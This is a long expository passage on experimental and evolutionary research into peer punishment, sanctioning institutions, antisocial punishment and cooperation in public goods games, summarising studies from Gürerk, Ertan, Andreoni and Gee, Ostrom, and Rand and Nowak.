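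Longer games helped only when members could chat. This is hard to reconcile with the Nottingham and Melbourne experiments, where groups benefited from longer games without chat. One possible explanation is that those participants started out less cooperative and had more to gain from a credible threat. The online games also lasted at most 30 rounds.

The benefit of longer games was smaller when members could see each other's earnings. People may become less willing to punish when they see that free riders, or members who leave the punishing to others, earn more than they do. Visible earnings may also make punishers worry about retaliation. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, but either would be a reason to be cautious about making every agent's earnings public.

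Rewards made games with punishment more efficient, but in some games each coin spent on a reward gave the recipient up to 1.5 coins, so rewards could themselves create money. One group of 15 used the chat to get everyone to spend all their coins on rewards each round. Their efficiency reached 27, far above any other group's, and Alsobay and colleagues excluded them as an outlier. Rewards may therefore raise efficiency without making punishment itself work better.

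The ratio between a punishment's impact and its cost mattered least of all the features. This may not conflict with the earlier experiments, which mainly concerned contributions and found that cheap, forceful punishment sustained them while weak punishment did not. A more forceful punishment point deters more free riding but also destroys more money, so the two effects on earnings could roughly cancel out. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more than the ratio, or that their model may have fitted accidental patterns in the first wave. Ambrus and Greiner did find that severity affected earnings, so it is too early to conclude that the ratio is unimportant.

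### Could anyone have predicted the results?

Alsobay and colleagues asked 553 people to predict how efficient groups would be with punishment in the second-wave games. Fifty-three were academics, including six who had published papers on public goods games, and the other 500 were members of the public. All 553 received the same information about each game as the model, which had made its predictions before the human forecasts were collected.

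None of the 553 beat the model. Measured against a baseline that always predicted the average efficiency from the first wave, the model explained 53% of the variation in results, the academics' averaged forecasts explained 2%, and the public's explained 5%. The academics could draw on decades of research on which features matter, but they predicted the combined effects of those features no better than the baseline did.

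The second wave had only 20 games, so the model's lead is less certain than it looks from these percentages. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage, in percentage points of error, was −0.10 to 3.71 over the academics' average forecast, which just includes zero, and 0.03 to 3.86 over the public, which just excludes it. The model also failed to predict almost half of the variation, even in games with participants much like those it had learned from.

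Those participants came from two online platforms, and nearly all were English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The experiment cannot show whether, in a city with more antisocial punishment, such as Athens, a chat window would help a group agree to fine free riders or help low contributors agree to fine generous members. Alsobay and colleagues expect their model to predict less well if the population varied too. In the MIT Sloan release, Almaatouq stresses the large gap between these games and real settings, and recommends that policymakers run a similar experiment in the setting they care about.

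## Punishment by vote, by hired enforcer and by custom

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter decided whether people could punish, and if they could, anyone could punish anyone. In the online experiment with 360 versions of the game, groups that could chat did much better, perhaps because members agreed on how to use their fines. Economists have tested several sanctioning institutions, which can make such agreements binding.

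### Choosing a group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had participants play 30 rounds of a public goods game in populations of 12. At the start of each round, every participant chose to join either a group with sanctions or a group without. In both groups, each member had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1. Before choosing again, participants saw the average contributions and earnings in both groups.

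| | With sanctions, first round | Without sanctions, first round | With sanctions, last round | Without sanctions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 53 | 78 | 6 |
| Average contribution | 13.0 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings | 39.2 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

The abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes, describes the group without sanctions as "fully depopulated", although six of the 84 participants were still in it at the end.

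Most people avoided the sanctioning group at first. Its members earned less than the others before the fifth round and more after it. By the last round they earned 51.4 tokens out of a possible 52. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed, so their normalised efficiency was 0.95.

Cooperative people choosing the sanctioning group could explain why it did well in the first round, but less easily in the last, when nearly everyone had joined, including many who had started in the other group. Rewards may also have encouraged people to contribute, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of punishment. The rewards only moved tokens from one member to another, so they could not create money.

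In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for success they had set in advance. In Zurich, 97% of participants ended up in the sanctioning group and earned nearly as much as in the original experiment. In Oxford, only 64% did, and they earned 1.3 tokens more than the people without sanctions, which was not a significant difference. Warsaw also missed the earnings criterion, although 83% of its participants joined the sanctioning group.

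The initial aversion to sanctions did not replicate. In every laboratory, more than half of the participants chose the sanctioning group in the first round.

The pandemic forced Lo Iacono and colleagues to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, so they have little evidence about places with more antisocial punishment. But they mention a similar experiment in Turkey that supported the original findings. This is encouraging because Istanbul was one of the cities where punishment did little to raise contributions, and being able to leave a badly run group may help protect people. Researchers have since offered language models the same choice between groups.

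People do not always choose sanctions, however. In another experiment, laboratory societies tried the game with and without peer punishment and then voted on which version to keep. No society voted for punishment when participants had no chance to build a reputation, and one in nine did when participants might meet again by chance. Support was lowest where punishment had cost people the most. Gürerk and his co-authors kept their populations together for 30 rounds, which gave time for later gains to make up for the early losses, so people in both experiments may have chosen whichever version earned them more.

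Whether people choose a rule by moving between communities or by voting can also affect which rule they prefer. In one game, some communities also punished members who refused to pay for enforcement, and people who could move freely favoured the communities that did not. When a single majority vote bound everyone for the whole game, people preferred the stricter rule. A binding vote lets people commit to a rule that each would be tempted to escape later.

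### Voting on who may be fined

Contributors who joined a sanctioning group were still exposed to antisocial punishment, because members could fine anyone they liked. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups vote on who could be punished. The journal version is *Who to punish?* (2009).

The participants were 160 students at Brown University, in fixed groups of four. On each ballot, they voted separately on whether members could fine people who gave less than the group's average, exactly the average, or more than the average. Half of the groups first played three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment. They then voted three times, and each vote set the rules for eight rounds. The other half voted before playing and again every six rounds.

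The groups held 160 votes, and none allowed members to punish above-average contributors. In 98 votes, groups allowed fines only for below-average contributors, and in 56 they banned all punishment. The other six allowed fines for people who gave exactly the average, with or without fines for those who gave less. Bans were the most common choice at first, but by the final vote nearly all groups allowed fines for low contributors.

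Some individual members, however, voted to allow fines for above-average contributors on 111 of the 640 ballots (17%), and low contributors were more likely to do so. If those voters were spread at random, about half of all groups contained at least one of them. One such person is enough to punish a contributor under the standard rules, but under majority rule three of the four members must agree, or two if somebody abstains. The vote therefore protected contributors without anyone having to become less hostile towards them.

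Ertan and colleagues estimated how the rule changed the incentive to contribute. The table shows how contributing one experimental dollar less changed a member's earnings, both in three rounds of unrestricted punishment and in the first three rounds after a group voted to allow fines only for low contributors.

| | Unrestricted punishment | Fines for low contributors only |
|---|---|---|
| Member who gives less than the others | −0.29 | −0.62 |
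| Member who gives more than the others | +0.98 | +0.60 |

Keeping a dollar always gains 0.60 before punishment. Under unrestricted punishment, a below-average contributor who kept it received about 0.89 more in fines, which made withholding unprofitable. But an above-average contributor who kept it received 0.38 less in fines, so generous members had more reason to cut back than they would have had without punishment. Of the 129 punishments in those three rounds, 28% were given to above-average contributors and 11% to people who had given everything.

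Restricting who could be punished raised contributions and efficiency. When two members of a group contributed different amounts, the one who gave less earned more in 72% of cases under unrestricted punishment and in 35% under the restricted rule.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the restriction. The experimenters imposed the unrestricted rounds, which always came first, whereas groups chose the restricted rule after they had some experience. Groups also did better after switching from a ban on punishment to fines for low contributors, but they chose when to switch. Assigning the rules at random would be a better test.

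The rule also prevents all fines when everyone gives nothing, because everyone then gives exactly the average. A group that has stopped cooperating therefore could not use punishment to restart cooperation until somebody contributed voluntarily.

Voting on each individual fine is more cumbersome than voting on a general rule. In *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, contributions were highest when individuals could punish and reward on their own, lower when a majority had to agree, and lowest when the decision had to be unanimous, because groups often failed to agree. In a different experiment, however, majority decisions about whom to punish worked better than either individual punishment or letting a single member decide. A low threshold for agreement may be a good compromise. Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, cite an experiment by Marco Casari and Luigi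 Luini in which a punishment took effect only if at least two members asked for it, and groups became better off over time.

### A hired enforcer

A group can also delegate punishment to someone else. Andreoni and Gee tested an enforcer, in practice a computer program, that fined only the lowest contributor. Each member of a four-person group received 5 tokens. A member earned $3 for each token they kept, while each contributed token paid $2 to every member, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor $1 and gave the other three members $6 in total. Each member earned $15 if nobody contributed and $40 if everyone contributed everything.

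The fine depended on the gap between the two lowest contributions:

fine = $3 × (second-lowest contribution − lowest contribution) + $3

If all four members gave the same amount but less than 5 tokens, each paid $3. If everyone gave 5, nobody paid.

Suppose the members give 0, 2, 4 and 5 tokens. The pot then pays $22 to each of them.

| Contribution | Earnings before the fine | Fine | Final earnings |
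|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $37 | $9 | $28 |
| 2 | $31 | – | $31 |
| 4 | $25 | – | $25 |
| 5 | $22 | – | $22 |

The free rider still earns more than the two most generous members, so the fine does not make the outcome fair. It only makes the lowest contributor worse off than the second-lowest, but that is enough to change the free rider's best choice. If the free rider had given 3 tokens, they would have earned $34, and the member who gave 2 would have paid the fine. The three extra tokens would have cost $3 and saved $9. The lowest contributor always earns more by overtaking the second-lowest, since each additional token costs $1 and saves $3.

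The member who gave 2 tokens now has the same reason to give more, and so does whoever is lowest after that. This continues until everyone gives 5, when nobody gains by changing their contribution. A member who then drops to 4 gains $1 but pays a $6 fine. As members try to avoid last place, their contributions converge and the fines shrink, so the enforcer rarely needs a large one. The enforcer also needs to know only the two lowest contributions and can ignore every other free rider. The largest possible fine is $18, for a member who gives nothing while the others give everything.

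This argument depends on people anticipating each other's reasoning over several steps, much like the argument for zero contributions in the standard game, where the prediction is wrong. Here the prediction was nearly right. When the experimenters imposed the enforcer after ten rounds without punishment, average contributions rose immediately. They averaged 4.57 tokens over the next ten rounds, compared with 1.56 before.

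In other sessions, hiring the enforcer cost each group $2, which members raised through voluntary payments. If the payments fell short, the experimenters returned them. Each member could have left the others to pay, as with any public good, but groups hired the enforcer 85% of the time and usually paid more than the required $2.

| First ten rounds | Next ten rounds | Contribution | Cost of punishment per person | Earnings |
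|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | Peer punishment | 4.11 | $5.86 | $30.69 |
| No punishment | Optional enforcer | 4.16 | $1.35 | $35.44 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment | 2.33 | $4.74 | $22.89 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment and optional enforcer | 3.67 | $2.45 | $31.87 |

Contributions are almost the same in the first two rows, and nearly all of the difference in earnings comes from the cost of punishment. Taking a dollar from someone cost more through the enforcer than through peer punishment, an average of $0.74 compared with $0.33. Groups with an enforcer still saved money because there were far fewer fines.

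When groups had both options, they hired the enforcer 72% of the time, and members then mostly stopped punishing each other. Peer punishment cost them $0.63 each in those rounds, compared with $4.74 in groups that had no enforcer. Revenge was also rare. Someone fined by the enforcer went on to punish another member in only four cases, although those fined could have suspected who had paid for the enforcer. When a group hires an enforcer, members have no obvious individual to blame. Andreoni and Gee compare this to asking a building superintendent to speak to a neighbour who leaves garbage in the common areas.

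The enforcer's advantage over peer punishment alone is less certain in the long run. In the sessions that started without punishment, earnings with the enforcer and with peer punishment were converging by the last five rounds. The enforcer was also a program that always applied a fixed rule, so grudges and favouritism could not affect its decisions. Andreoni and Gee warn that a person in the same position might abuse the power. An AI agent that decides for itself whom to fine would be closer to that person than to the program.

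Some evidence suggests that people can do the job. O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt (2009), in *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*, gave one member of each group the sole power to punish, and those members punished enough to sustain cooperation. Some evolutionary models also predict that one punisher per group can be enough. This arrangement solves the problem of second-order free riders, since the punisher can't leave the job to anyone else, and it prevents several members from fining the same person. But without a majority vote, nobody can stop a sole punisher who wants to fine generous members.

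### Punishing on bad information

The hired enforcer always knew exactly who had contributed the least. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) tested what happens when punishers might be wrong. Groups of four in Bonn played ten rounds with the same returns as in the standard game. Each member saw a number for each other member's contribution. With a fixed probability, known to everyone, the number was correct, and otherwise it was random between 0 and 20. The numbers were drawn separately for each member, so two people could see different numbers for the same contribution.

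| Chance that a signal is correct | Can members punish? | Average contribution | How often members punished | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | about 35.5 |
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | about 35.5 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | about 35.3 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 31.2 |

(The first row uses the Bonn groups from the sixteen-city study. The approximate earnings follow from the contributions, the punishment points and the rules, and include 10 extra tokens that each member received every round.)

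When 10% of signals were wrong, contributions barely fell, but the small gain in earnings from punishment disappeared. When half were wrong, groups that could punish earned about 4 tokens less per person each round than groups that couldn't. The groups that could punish realised 10% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 56% when signals were accurate.

Grechenig and colleagues found that people punished about twice as often with the least reliable signals as with accurate ones, though the researchers had expected people to punish less when they were less sure of the facts. Each punishment was slightly milder, but the total still rose. Punishers did make some allowance for error. When half the signals were wrong, they reacted only about a third as strongly to an apparent shortfall.

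Both the errors and this caution weakened deterrence. When half the signals were wrong, a member who gave all 20 tokens appeared on average to have given 14.75, and a member who gave nothing appeared to have given 5.25. The visible difference was less than half the real one, and punishers also responded less to that difference. Withholding a token therefore brought little additional punishment, even though there was more punishment overall.

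Wrongful punishment becomes common even at fairly low error rates. If 10% of signals are wrong, then when three others observe a full contributor, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them sees a number that is too low. If half of the signals are wrong, the chance is almost 88%.

People who were punished despite contributing the average or more cut their next contribution by roughly half a token for each punishment point. They knew that the punisher might have made an honest mistake, but they were not clearly more forgiving when signals were unreliable. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some forgiveness. Punished members who had contributed less than average raised their contributions by about 0.7 tokens per point.

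In the experiment by Ambrus and Greiner, the standard form of punishment lowered earnings when information was inaccurate. The record showed one contribution in ten as a failure to contribute, but never showed a free rider as contributing. Every error was therefore a possible reason to punish a cooperator, and everyone in the group saw the same false record. This may partly explain why a 10% error rate did more damage there than in Bonn, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

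A hired enforcer can coordinate punishment, but it would have the same problem because it also needs accurate information. If all four members contribute everything and an enforcer misreads each contribution 10% of the time, at least one member will wrongly appear to have given less in about a third of rounds. Under the formula Andreoni and Gee used, the fine would grow with the size of the error.

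People seem to consider this when deciding whom to trust with sanctions. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let participants move between groups with different institutions and varied how well they could see each other's contributions. The popularity of a central punisher depended on how visible contributions were and on whether the punisher spared cooperative members. Grechenig and colleagues suggest demanding a high standard of proof when reliable information is unavailable, even if nobody can then punish.

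### Does peer punishment happen outside the laboratory?

Andreoni and Gee observe that people outside the laboratory seldom fine each other as participants do. They more often rely on someone with a recognised role, such as a department head, a team captain or a homeowners' association. Perhaps people punish so much in experiments partly because experimenters give them no other way to respond.

The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) developed this doubt into a general critique. He accepted a narrow reading of the experiments, that many people are willing to pay to punish under laboratory conditions. But he argued that the anthropological and historical record gives little support to a wide reading, that costly punishment by individuals explains how people sustain cooperation in real life. Small societies without courts or police do punish people who break their norms, but mainly through gossip,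 ridicule and exclusion, which demand little of each individual. When they use violence, the group usually agrees on it beforehand, so that no single punisher bears the burden or faces revenge alone.

Simon Gächter, one of the economists behind the Zurich experiments, replied that punishment should be rare wherever it works, because people who expect to be punished for free riding will contribute. The 30-round games in Melbourne fit this reply, since punishment under the standard rules fell over time while contributions rose.

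The reply is reasonable, but it makes the record much less informative, since an observer would see few punishments whether people feared them or nobody bothered to impose them. To tell these explanations apart, the observer has to see what happens after someone breaks a norm. The reply also doesn't address Guala's point about the form of punishment. If individuals even occasionally punish others at great personal loss, some of those cases should appear in the record.

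To see whether people punish strangers outside the laboratory, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis (2012) had actors break norms in the main underground station in Athens. The actors either littered or blocked the side of the escalator that people use for walking. The station was so busy that bystanders had almost no chance of meeting the actor again, and so had nothing to gain from correcting them. Some did so anyway, but most did not. Fewer people reacted to littering than to blocking the escalator, although more people knew the norm against littering. This is possibly because blocking the escalator delays a particular person, who then has a personal reason to object.

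With Bettina Rockenbach, they ran another experiment in Germany, published in 2014, that gave bystanders an easier way to punish, which was to withhold help. Some bystanders could reprimand an actor who had littered. Others saw the same actor drop belongings and could choose whether to help pick them up. People punished in both ways, but they were less likely to confront the actor directly when they could withhold help instead. Strangers were no more helpful to people who had enforced the norm. The results support Guala's claim that people prefer sanctions that demand little of them, but contradict any stronger claim that they never use more demanding ones.

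The same three researchers reported in 2016 that bystanders did not punish a more serious littering violation more often than a minor one, whether directly or by withholding help. People were more worried about retaliation when the violation was worse. In the laboratory, by contrast, larger shortfalls drew more punishment. The deterrence condition requires punishment to increase with the amount someone withholds. If it stays the same, it gives a person who has decided to break the norm no reason to choose a smaller violation over a larger one.

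These field experiments involved brief encounters between strangers over minor offences, so they show little about neighbours or colleagues, who have more to gain from changing each other's behaviour and more to fear from a feud. They also measured only how people treat someone who breaks a norm. Because they did not test whether people punish someone who does more than their share, they don't show how common antisocial punishment is in everyday life.

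### Graduated sanctions

Communities that manage a shared resource for generations are a closer match to the repeated game. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared successful and failed attempts to share resources such as alpine pastures, forests and irrigation systems. The successful communities had several features in common, including monitors who were users themselves or accountable to the users, and graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence and the number of previous ones.

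A first fine was often far smaller than what the offender could gain by breaking the rule, so its size alone would not deter people. Ostrom argued that people in these communities follow the rules largely because they believe that most others do too. An offender who is given even a small fine learns that someone is watching, and everyone else is reassured that they are not being exploited. Someone who broke a rule in an emergency can pay the fine without much resentment. Repeat offenders eventually face a serious penalty or exclusion.

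Graduated sanctions also work well when enforcers make mistakes. A wrongful first fine does little harm, and an innocent person is unlikely to receive several in a row unless the errors are systematic. In the Melbourne experiment, by contrast, one very harsh response to a single lapse started a feud.

The communities also had ways to pay for enforcement. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who caught people exceeding their grazing quota could keep half of the fine. In some Japanese villages, the guards who patrolled the common forests could demand money and sake from people they caught. These payments solve the problem of second-order free riders, but they also give enforcers a reason to invent offences, so making enforcers accountable to the users matters as much as the fines.

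Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies, and nobody assigned graduated sanctions to some villages and harsher ones to others. Mild sanctions could partly result from success, since a community that already cooperates has little need for severe ones. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for her principles overall, but most of those studies have the same limitation. The people in Ostrom's cases also shared a history, could talk to each other and could change rules that worked badly, so a group that copied only the schedule of fines might not get the same results.

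## Evolutionary and learning models in which any strategy may punish

The villages in Ostrom's study used fines to protect pastures and forests, but fines can also keep a useless or harmful rule in place. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed this with an evolutionary model, in which players' strategies become more common if they earn more, because their holders have more children or because other players copy them. The model can show which behaviour would last once everyone had adopted it and which could spread from a few players to the rest, but it can't predict what a particular group of students will do.

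### When a rule survives

Suppose everyone in a group follows some rule and fines anyone who breaks it. A member who breaks the rule saves the cost of following it, but still benefits from the fact that everyone else follows it. The rule therefore survives if

expected fine for breaking the rule > net personal cost of following it

The net personal cost is what a member gives up by following the rule, minus what that member gets back. This is the deterrence condition from the standard game, applied to any rule. It doesn't depend on what the rule does for the rest of the group.

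In a hypothetical example, the members of two groups of four each receive 20 tokens per round. One group plays the standard game and requires everyone to contribute all 20 tokens, at a net cost of 12 tokens each. The other requires everyone to destroy 12 tokens. In both groups, if one member breaks the rule, each of the other three assigns that member two punishment points at the standard prices. The rule-breaker receives six points and loses 18 tokens.

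| Rule | Each member earns if all comply | Lone rule-breaker, before the fine | Lone rule-breaker, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute 20 tokens | 32 | 44 | 26 |
| Destroy 12 tokens | 8 | 20 | 2 |

Breaking either rule leaves a member 6 tokens worse off, so both rules are equally stable. Members of the second group would each have 20 tokens if they all dropped the rule together, but nobody gains by dropping it alone.

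The example assumes that members are willing to punish, although it costs each of them 2 tokens whenever somebody breaks the rule. Henrich and Boyd (2001) use Boyd and Richerson's model to explain why this assumption is a problem. Even if punishers gain more than they spend, punishment can spread only to a modest share of the group, because second-order free riders do even better.

Boyd and Richerson proposed a "moralistic" strategy that also punishes anyone who fails to punish. In the example, a member who refuses to fine a rule-breaker saves 2 tokens and then loses 18. The strategy solves the problem of second-order free riders, but it enforces the useless rule just as well. Members could end up fining each other for not enforcing a rule they would all be better off without.

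The temptation to stop punishing is also much weaker than the temptation to stop contributing, at least when few people break the rule. If each member breaks it in one round out of a hundred, a punisher in the example pays 0.06 tokens per round on average, while following the rule costs 12 tokens. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) built a model on this difference in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. In the model, punishing costs so little once a rule is established that even weak competition between groups can sustain punishment, including in large groups of unrelated people.

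Competition between groups also gives useful rules an advantage that they lack within a group. A group whose members earn 32 tokens each is more likely to grow, or to attract imitators, than one whose members earn 8. But this requires several groups with different rules, and the poorer ones must be able to fail or change.

Being able to leave might help too. One later model, in which players could stay out of the joint project, suggested that punishment can enforce only rules that make people better off. The example shows why this is plausible. If members can leave and keep their 20 tokens, they will stay in a group that earns 32 but not in one that earns 8. However, this depends on whom the model allows players to punish. If members also fine people the same 18 tokens for leaving, a lone leaver is left with 2 tokens, and the useless rule is stable again.

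### Giving every strategy the power to punish

Most early models allowed only cooperators to punish, and they could punish only defectors, who take part in the game but contribute nothing. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) used this restriction in a game that players could decline to join. They found that the freedom to stay out helped costly punishment become established in the population.

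*The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed the earlier models' restriction on who could punish whom. In its model, players meet in random groups, and each chooses to cooperate, to defect or to be a "loner", who stays out and receives a fixed payment. Each player also decides separately whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners. The three actions and three yes-or-no decisions make 24 strategies. The earlier models used only four of these: the three actions without punishment, and cooperators who punish defectors.

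For their main illustration, Rand and Nowak used a population of 100 and groups of five. A cooperator pays 1 unit into the pot, which the game triples and divides equally among the participants. A loner receives 1 unit. Punishing somebody costs 0.3 units and takes 1 unit from the target. A participant's payoff is:

payoff = share of the pot − own contribution − 0.3 × (players punished) − 1 × (punishments received)

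Each player earns 2 units if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects. The table shows what happens when one player with a different strategy appears in a population where everyone else behaves the same way.

| Everyone else | They earn about | Newcomer | Newcomer earns if nobody punishes | Newcomer earns if everyone else punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2 | Defector | 2.4 | −1.6 |
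| Defectors | 0 | Loner | 1 | −3 |
| Loners | 1 | Cooperator | 1 | −3 |

Without punishment, the population cycles from cooperators to defectors to loners and back. Defectors take over because they do better than the cooperators they exploit. Once defectors have nobody left to exploit, loners do better and replace them. A single cooperator among loners has no partner and earns the same as they do, but a second may appear by chance, and two cooperators who meet earn 2 units each. Cooperation then spreads, and defectors can exploit it again.

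Punishment can stop this cycle at any point. Cooperators can protect themselves by punishing defectors, but defectors can just as easily protect themselves by punishing loners, and loners by punishing cooperators. Members of the majority lose little by punishing because they rarely meet a newcomer, while the newcomer faces four punishers at once.

Rand and Nowak let strategies spread by imitation. One player at a time switches to another's strategy, and the chance of copying a player rises exponentially with that player's payoff. A defector who appears among punishing cooperators is about 35 times less likely to be copied than any one of them. Very occasionally, a player tries a strategy at random. The researchers calculated what share of the time the population would spend with each strategy in the long run, and averaged the results over 100,000 different sets of payoffs.

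| Who may punish | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Only cooperators, and only defectors as targets | 87% | 6% | 8% |
| Anyone, with anyone as target | 34% | 30% | 37% |

When everyone could punish, punishment no longer benefited cooperation. Overall, adding punishment replaced some of the loners with defectors, which is worse because a population of defectors earns nothing. Cooperators made up more than half of the population in fewer than 2% of the 100,000 cases.

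The three most common strategies were loners who punished only cooperators (21.8%), cooperators who punished only defectors (21.3%) and defectors who punished only loners (20.0%). Each punishes the type that would otherwise replace it. Strategies that punish their own kind almost vanished. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment in their model is a self-interested way of holding off competitors. It preserves whichever strategy is already established, much as Boyd and Richerson had found that it preserves established rules.

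More forceful punishment didn't help cooperators either. In the cases where cooperation exceeded 65%, a punishment removed 0.11 units on average, compared with 7.45 units across all cases. Cooperation did best when the pot's return was high and punishment was nearly harmless. Forceful punishment worked better in the laboratory, where participants mostly punished free riders. If all types of player are equally ready to punish, more forceful punishment makes every type harder to displace.

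Cooperation stayed at about 34% when players experimented with new strategies more often, although the share of players who punished cooperators fell from 40% to 25% at the highest rate of experimentation.

### How far to trust the model

About four-fifths of the players who punished cooperators were loners. These players stay out of the joint project, yet seek out those who joined it and give up some of their own payoff to harm them. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that this sounds odd, but point out that loners who punish cooperators outcompete loners who don't. Workers who refuse to join a collective effort and harass those who do may be a real example.

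Cooperation fails in Rand and Nowak's model because loners, who stay outside the game, can punish the players inside it. In a later version of the model, cooperation could succeed again if defectors could punish cooperators but loners could not. Antisocial punishment therefore does not prevent cooperation in every such model.

A related model from 2010 had no loners. Its players interacted with their neighbours on a grid, which often helps cooperators because they can cluster together. Under at least one way of updating strategies, allowing antisocial punishment still prevented a few cooperators from spreading through a population of defectors. So the problem also occurs in games where participation is compulsory.

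Rand and Nowak also ran their model on the compulsory game, which most experiments use. Cooperation almost vanished, and the population split evenly between defectors who punished nobody and defectors who punished cooperators. Students in all sixteen cities behaved very differently. Rand and Nowak accept that a model of the compulsory game cannot explain how people play it. They suggest that people bring habits into the laboratory that they, or their ancestors, acquired in situations where staying out was possible.

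In one online test of this idea, 73 people chose between playing a public goods game with an endowment of 40 cents and taking a fixed 50 cents. Everyone then played a compulsory version with new partners, in which those who had chosen to play earlier contributed 30.8 cents on average and those who had stayed out contributed 19.7. Some apparent free riders in the standard game may therefore be people who would rather not play.

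In the other experiment, 196 people made the same choice and then played a compulsory game with punishment. Those who had stayed out spent about 2.4 cents punishing each person who contributed at least as much as they did, while those who had played spent 1.2 cents. They also punished full contributors more, even after Rand and Nowak controlled for the punisher's own contribution. But they punished low contributors just as much as the others did, whereas the successful loners in the model mostly punished only cooperators. The experiment supports a link between staying out and antisocial punishment but does not show that evolution produced it. Distrust of strangers, for example, might lead people to do both.

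The model is also limited because nobody in it changes their behaviour in response to a fine. A punished defector keeps defecting until they happen to copy somebody else. In the Zurich experiments, by contrast, people usually gave more after being punished. The model leaves out the most direct way punishment raises contributions, so it may be too pessimistic.

Rand and Nowak's calculations may also be wrong about defectors. Defectors who punish other defectors practically died out in them, yet free riders in several experiments paid to punish low contributors. In another evolutionary model, which allowed for such "selfish punishers", they could coexist with altruists. They keep selfishness from taking over by punishing other selfish players, and their gains from free riding make up for what they lose by punishing. A population could therefore benefit from punishers who don't cooperate themselves.

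### What gives cooperators an advantage

Punishment needs some additional feature to help cooperators more than others. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) similarly observes that, across the research, models have solved free riding and second-order free riding together only where something else already favoured cooperation, such as competition between groups, reputation, voluntary participation or a tendency to interact with neighbours.

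Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen (2012) added reputation. In their model, players may know how the people they meet have punished in the past, and some cooperate only with those known to punish free riders, so punishers earn back what they spend. In the standard game, a member who spends a few tokens on punishment and gets one other person to contribute 20 tokens as a result receives 8 tokens back from the pot.

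By contrast, a reputation for punishing cooperators gives others a reason to withhold their contributions from the punisher, who then loses those 8 tokens. Hilbe and Traulsen found that cooperation and punishment could both spread even when they started out rare, and that players punished only those who failed to cooperate. Because the players could also have chosen antisocial punishment, this result answers Rand and Nowak without returning to the older restriction.

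The answer depends on players knowing who punished whom. Some participants in the Melbourne experiment used that knowledge to carry on feuds. Players in Hilbe and Traulsen's model copy whichever strategy earns most, so they don't pursue grudges.

Reputation can also make punishment unnecessary. In an analysis of social norms where players decide whether to help someone based on that person's reputation, costly punishment usually lowered the population's average earnings. In most cases, players did better by refusing to help defectors. Similarly, the highest earners in the two-person experiment answered defection with defection, and the bystanders in Germany preferred to withhold help.

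Boyd, Gintis and Bowles added coordination to models of punishment in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010). They observe that people often gang up on free riders, whereas punishers in earlier models each acted alone. In their model, members first signal whether they are willing to punish, and those who are willing do so only if enough others are too. Each punisher also loses less as more people join in, according to Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*.

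This rule solves the problem of how punishment gets started. A lone punisher in a group of free riders finds no support and does not punish, so it avoids the money it would normally waste on people who won't change. Groups that happen to contain enough punishers discipline their free riders and earn more. However, the model covers only the punishment of defectors, and the rule would not stop several exploiters from signaling to each other and ganging up on a contributor. The quorum would protect contributors only where the people willing to punish them are too few to meet it, as in the votes at Brown University.

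Karl Sigmund and co-authors (2010) studied pooled punishment, in which players pay into a fund for fines before the game begins. Players who don't pay are easy to identify even if nobody free rides, so they can be fined too. With peer punishment, a player who would never punish looks like any other cooperator until there is somebody to punish. The disadvantage of a fund is that its supporters pay even when no one needs punishing.

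Like the older models of peer punishment, this model did not allow funds for punishing cooperators. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) added them, letting players support a fund that fines defectors, a fund that fines cooperators, both or neither.

When players could not see which funds existed before deciding whether to contribute, adding the antisocial fund lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points. This is much less than the 53-point drop in Rand and Nowak's model, but there was also less cooperation to lose, since 44% of players were loners even without antisocial funds. The antisocial fund never became common, but it lowered cooperation by making it easier for defectors to replace cooperators.

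### Why visible institutions help

The result was very different when players could see which funds existed before deciding how to act. This allowed 65 possible strategies, but the population almost always settled into a mixture of two types. A minority of supporters paid for the fund against defectors and cooperated when it existed. The rest were opportunists, who paid for no fund but cooperated when that one existed and defected when it didn't.

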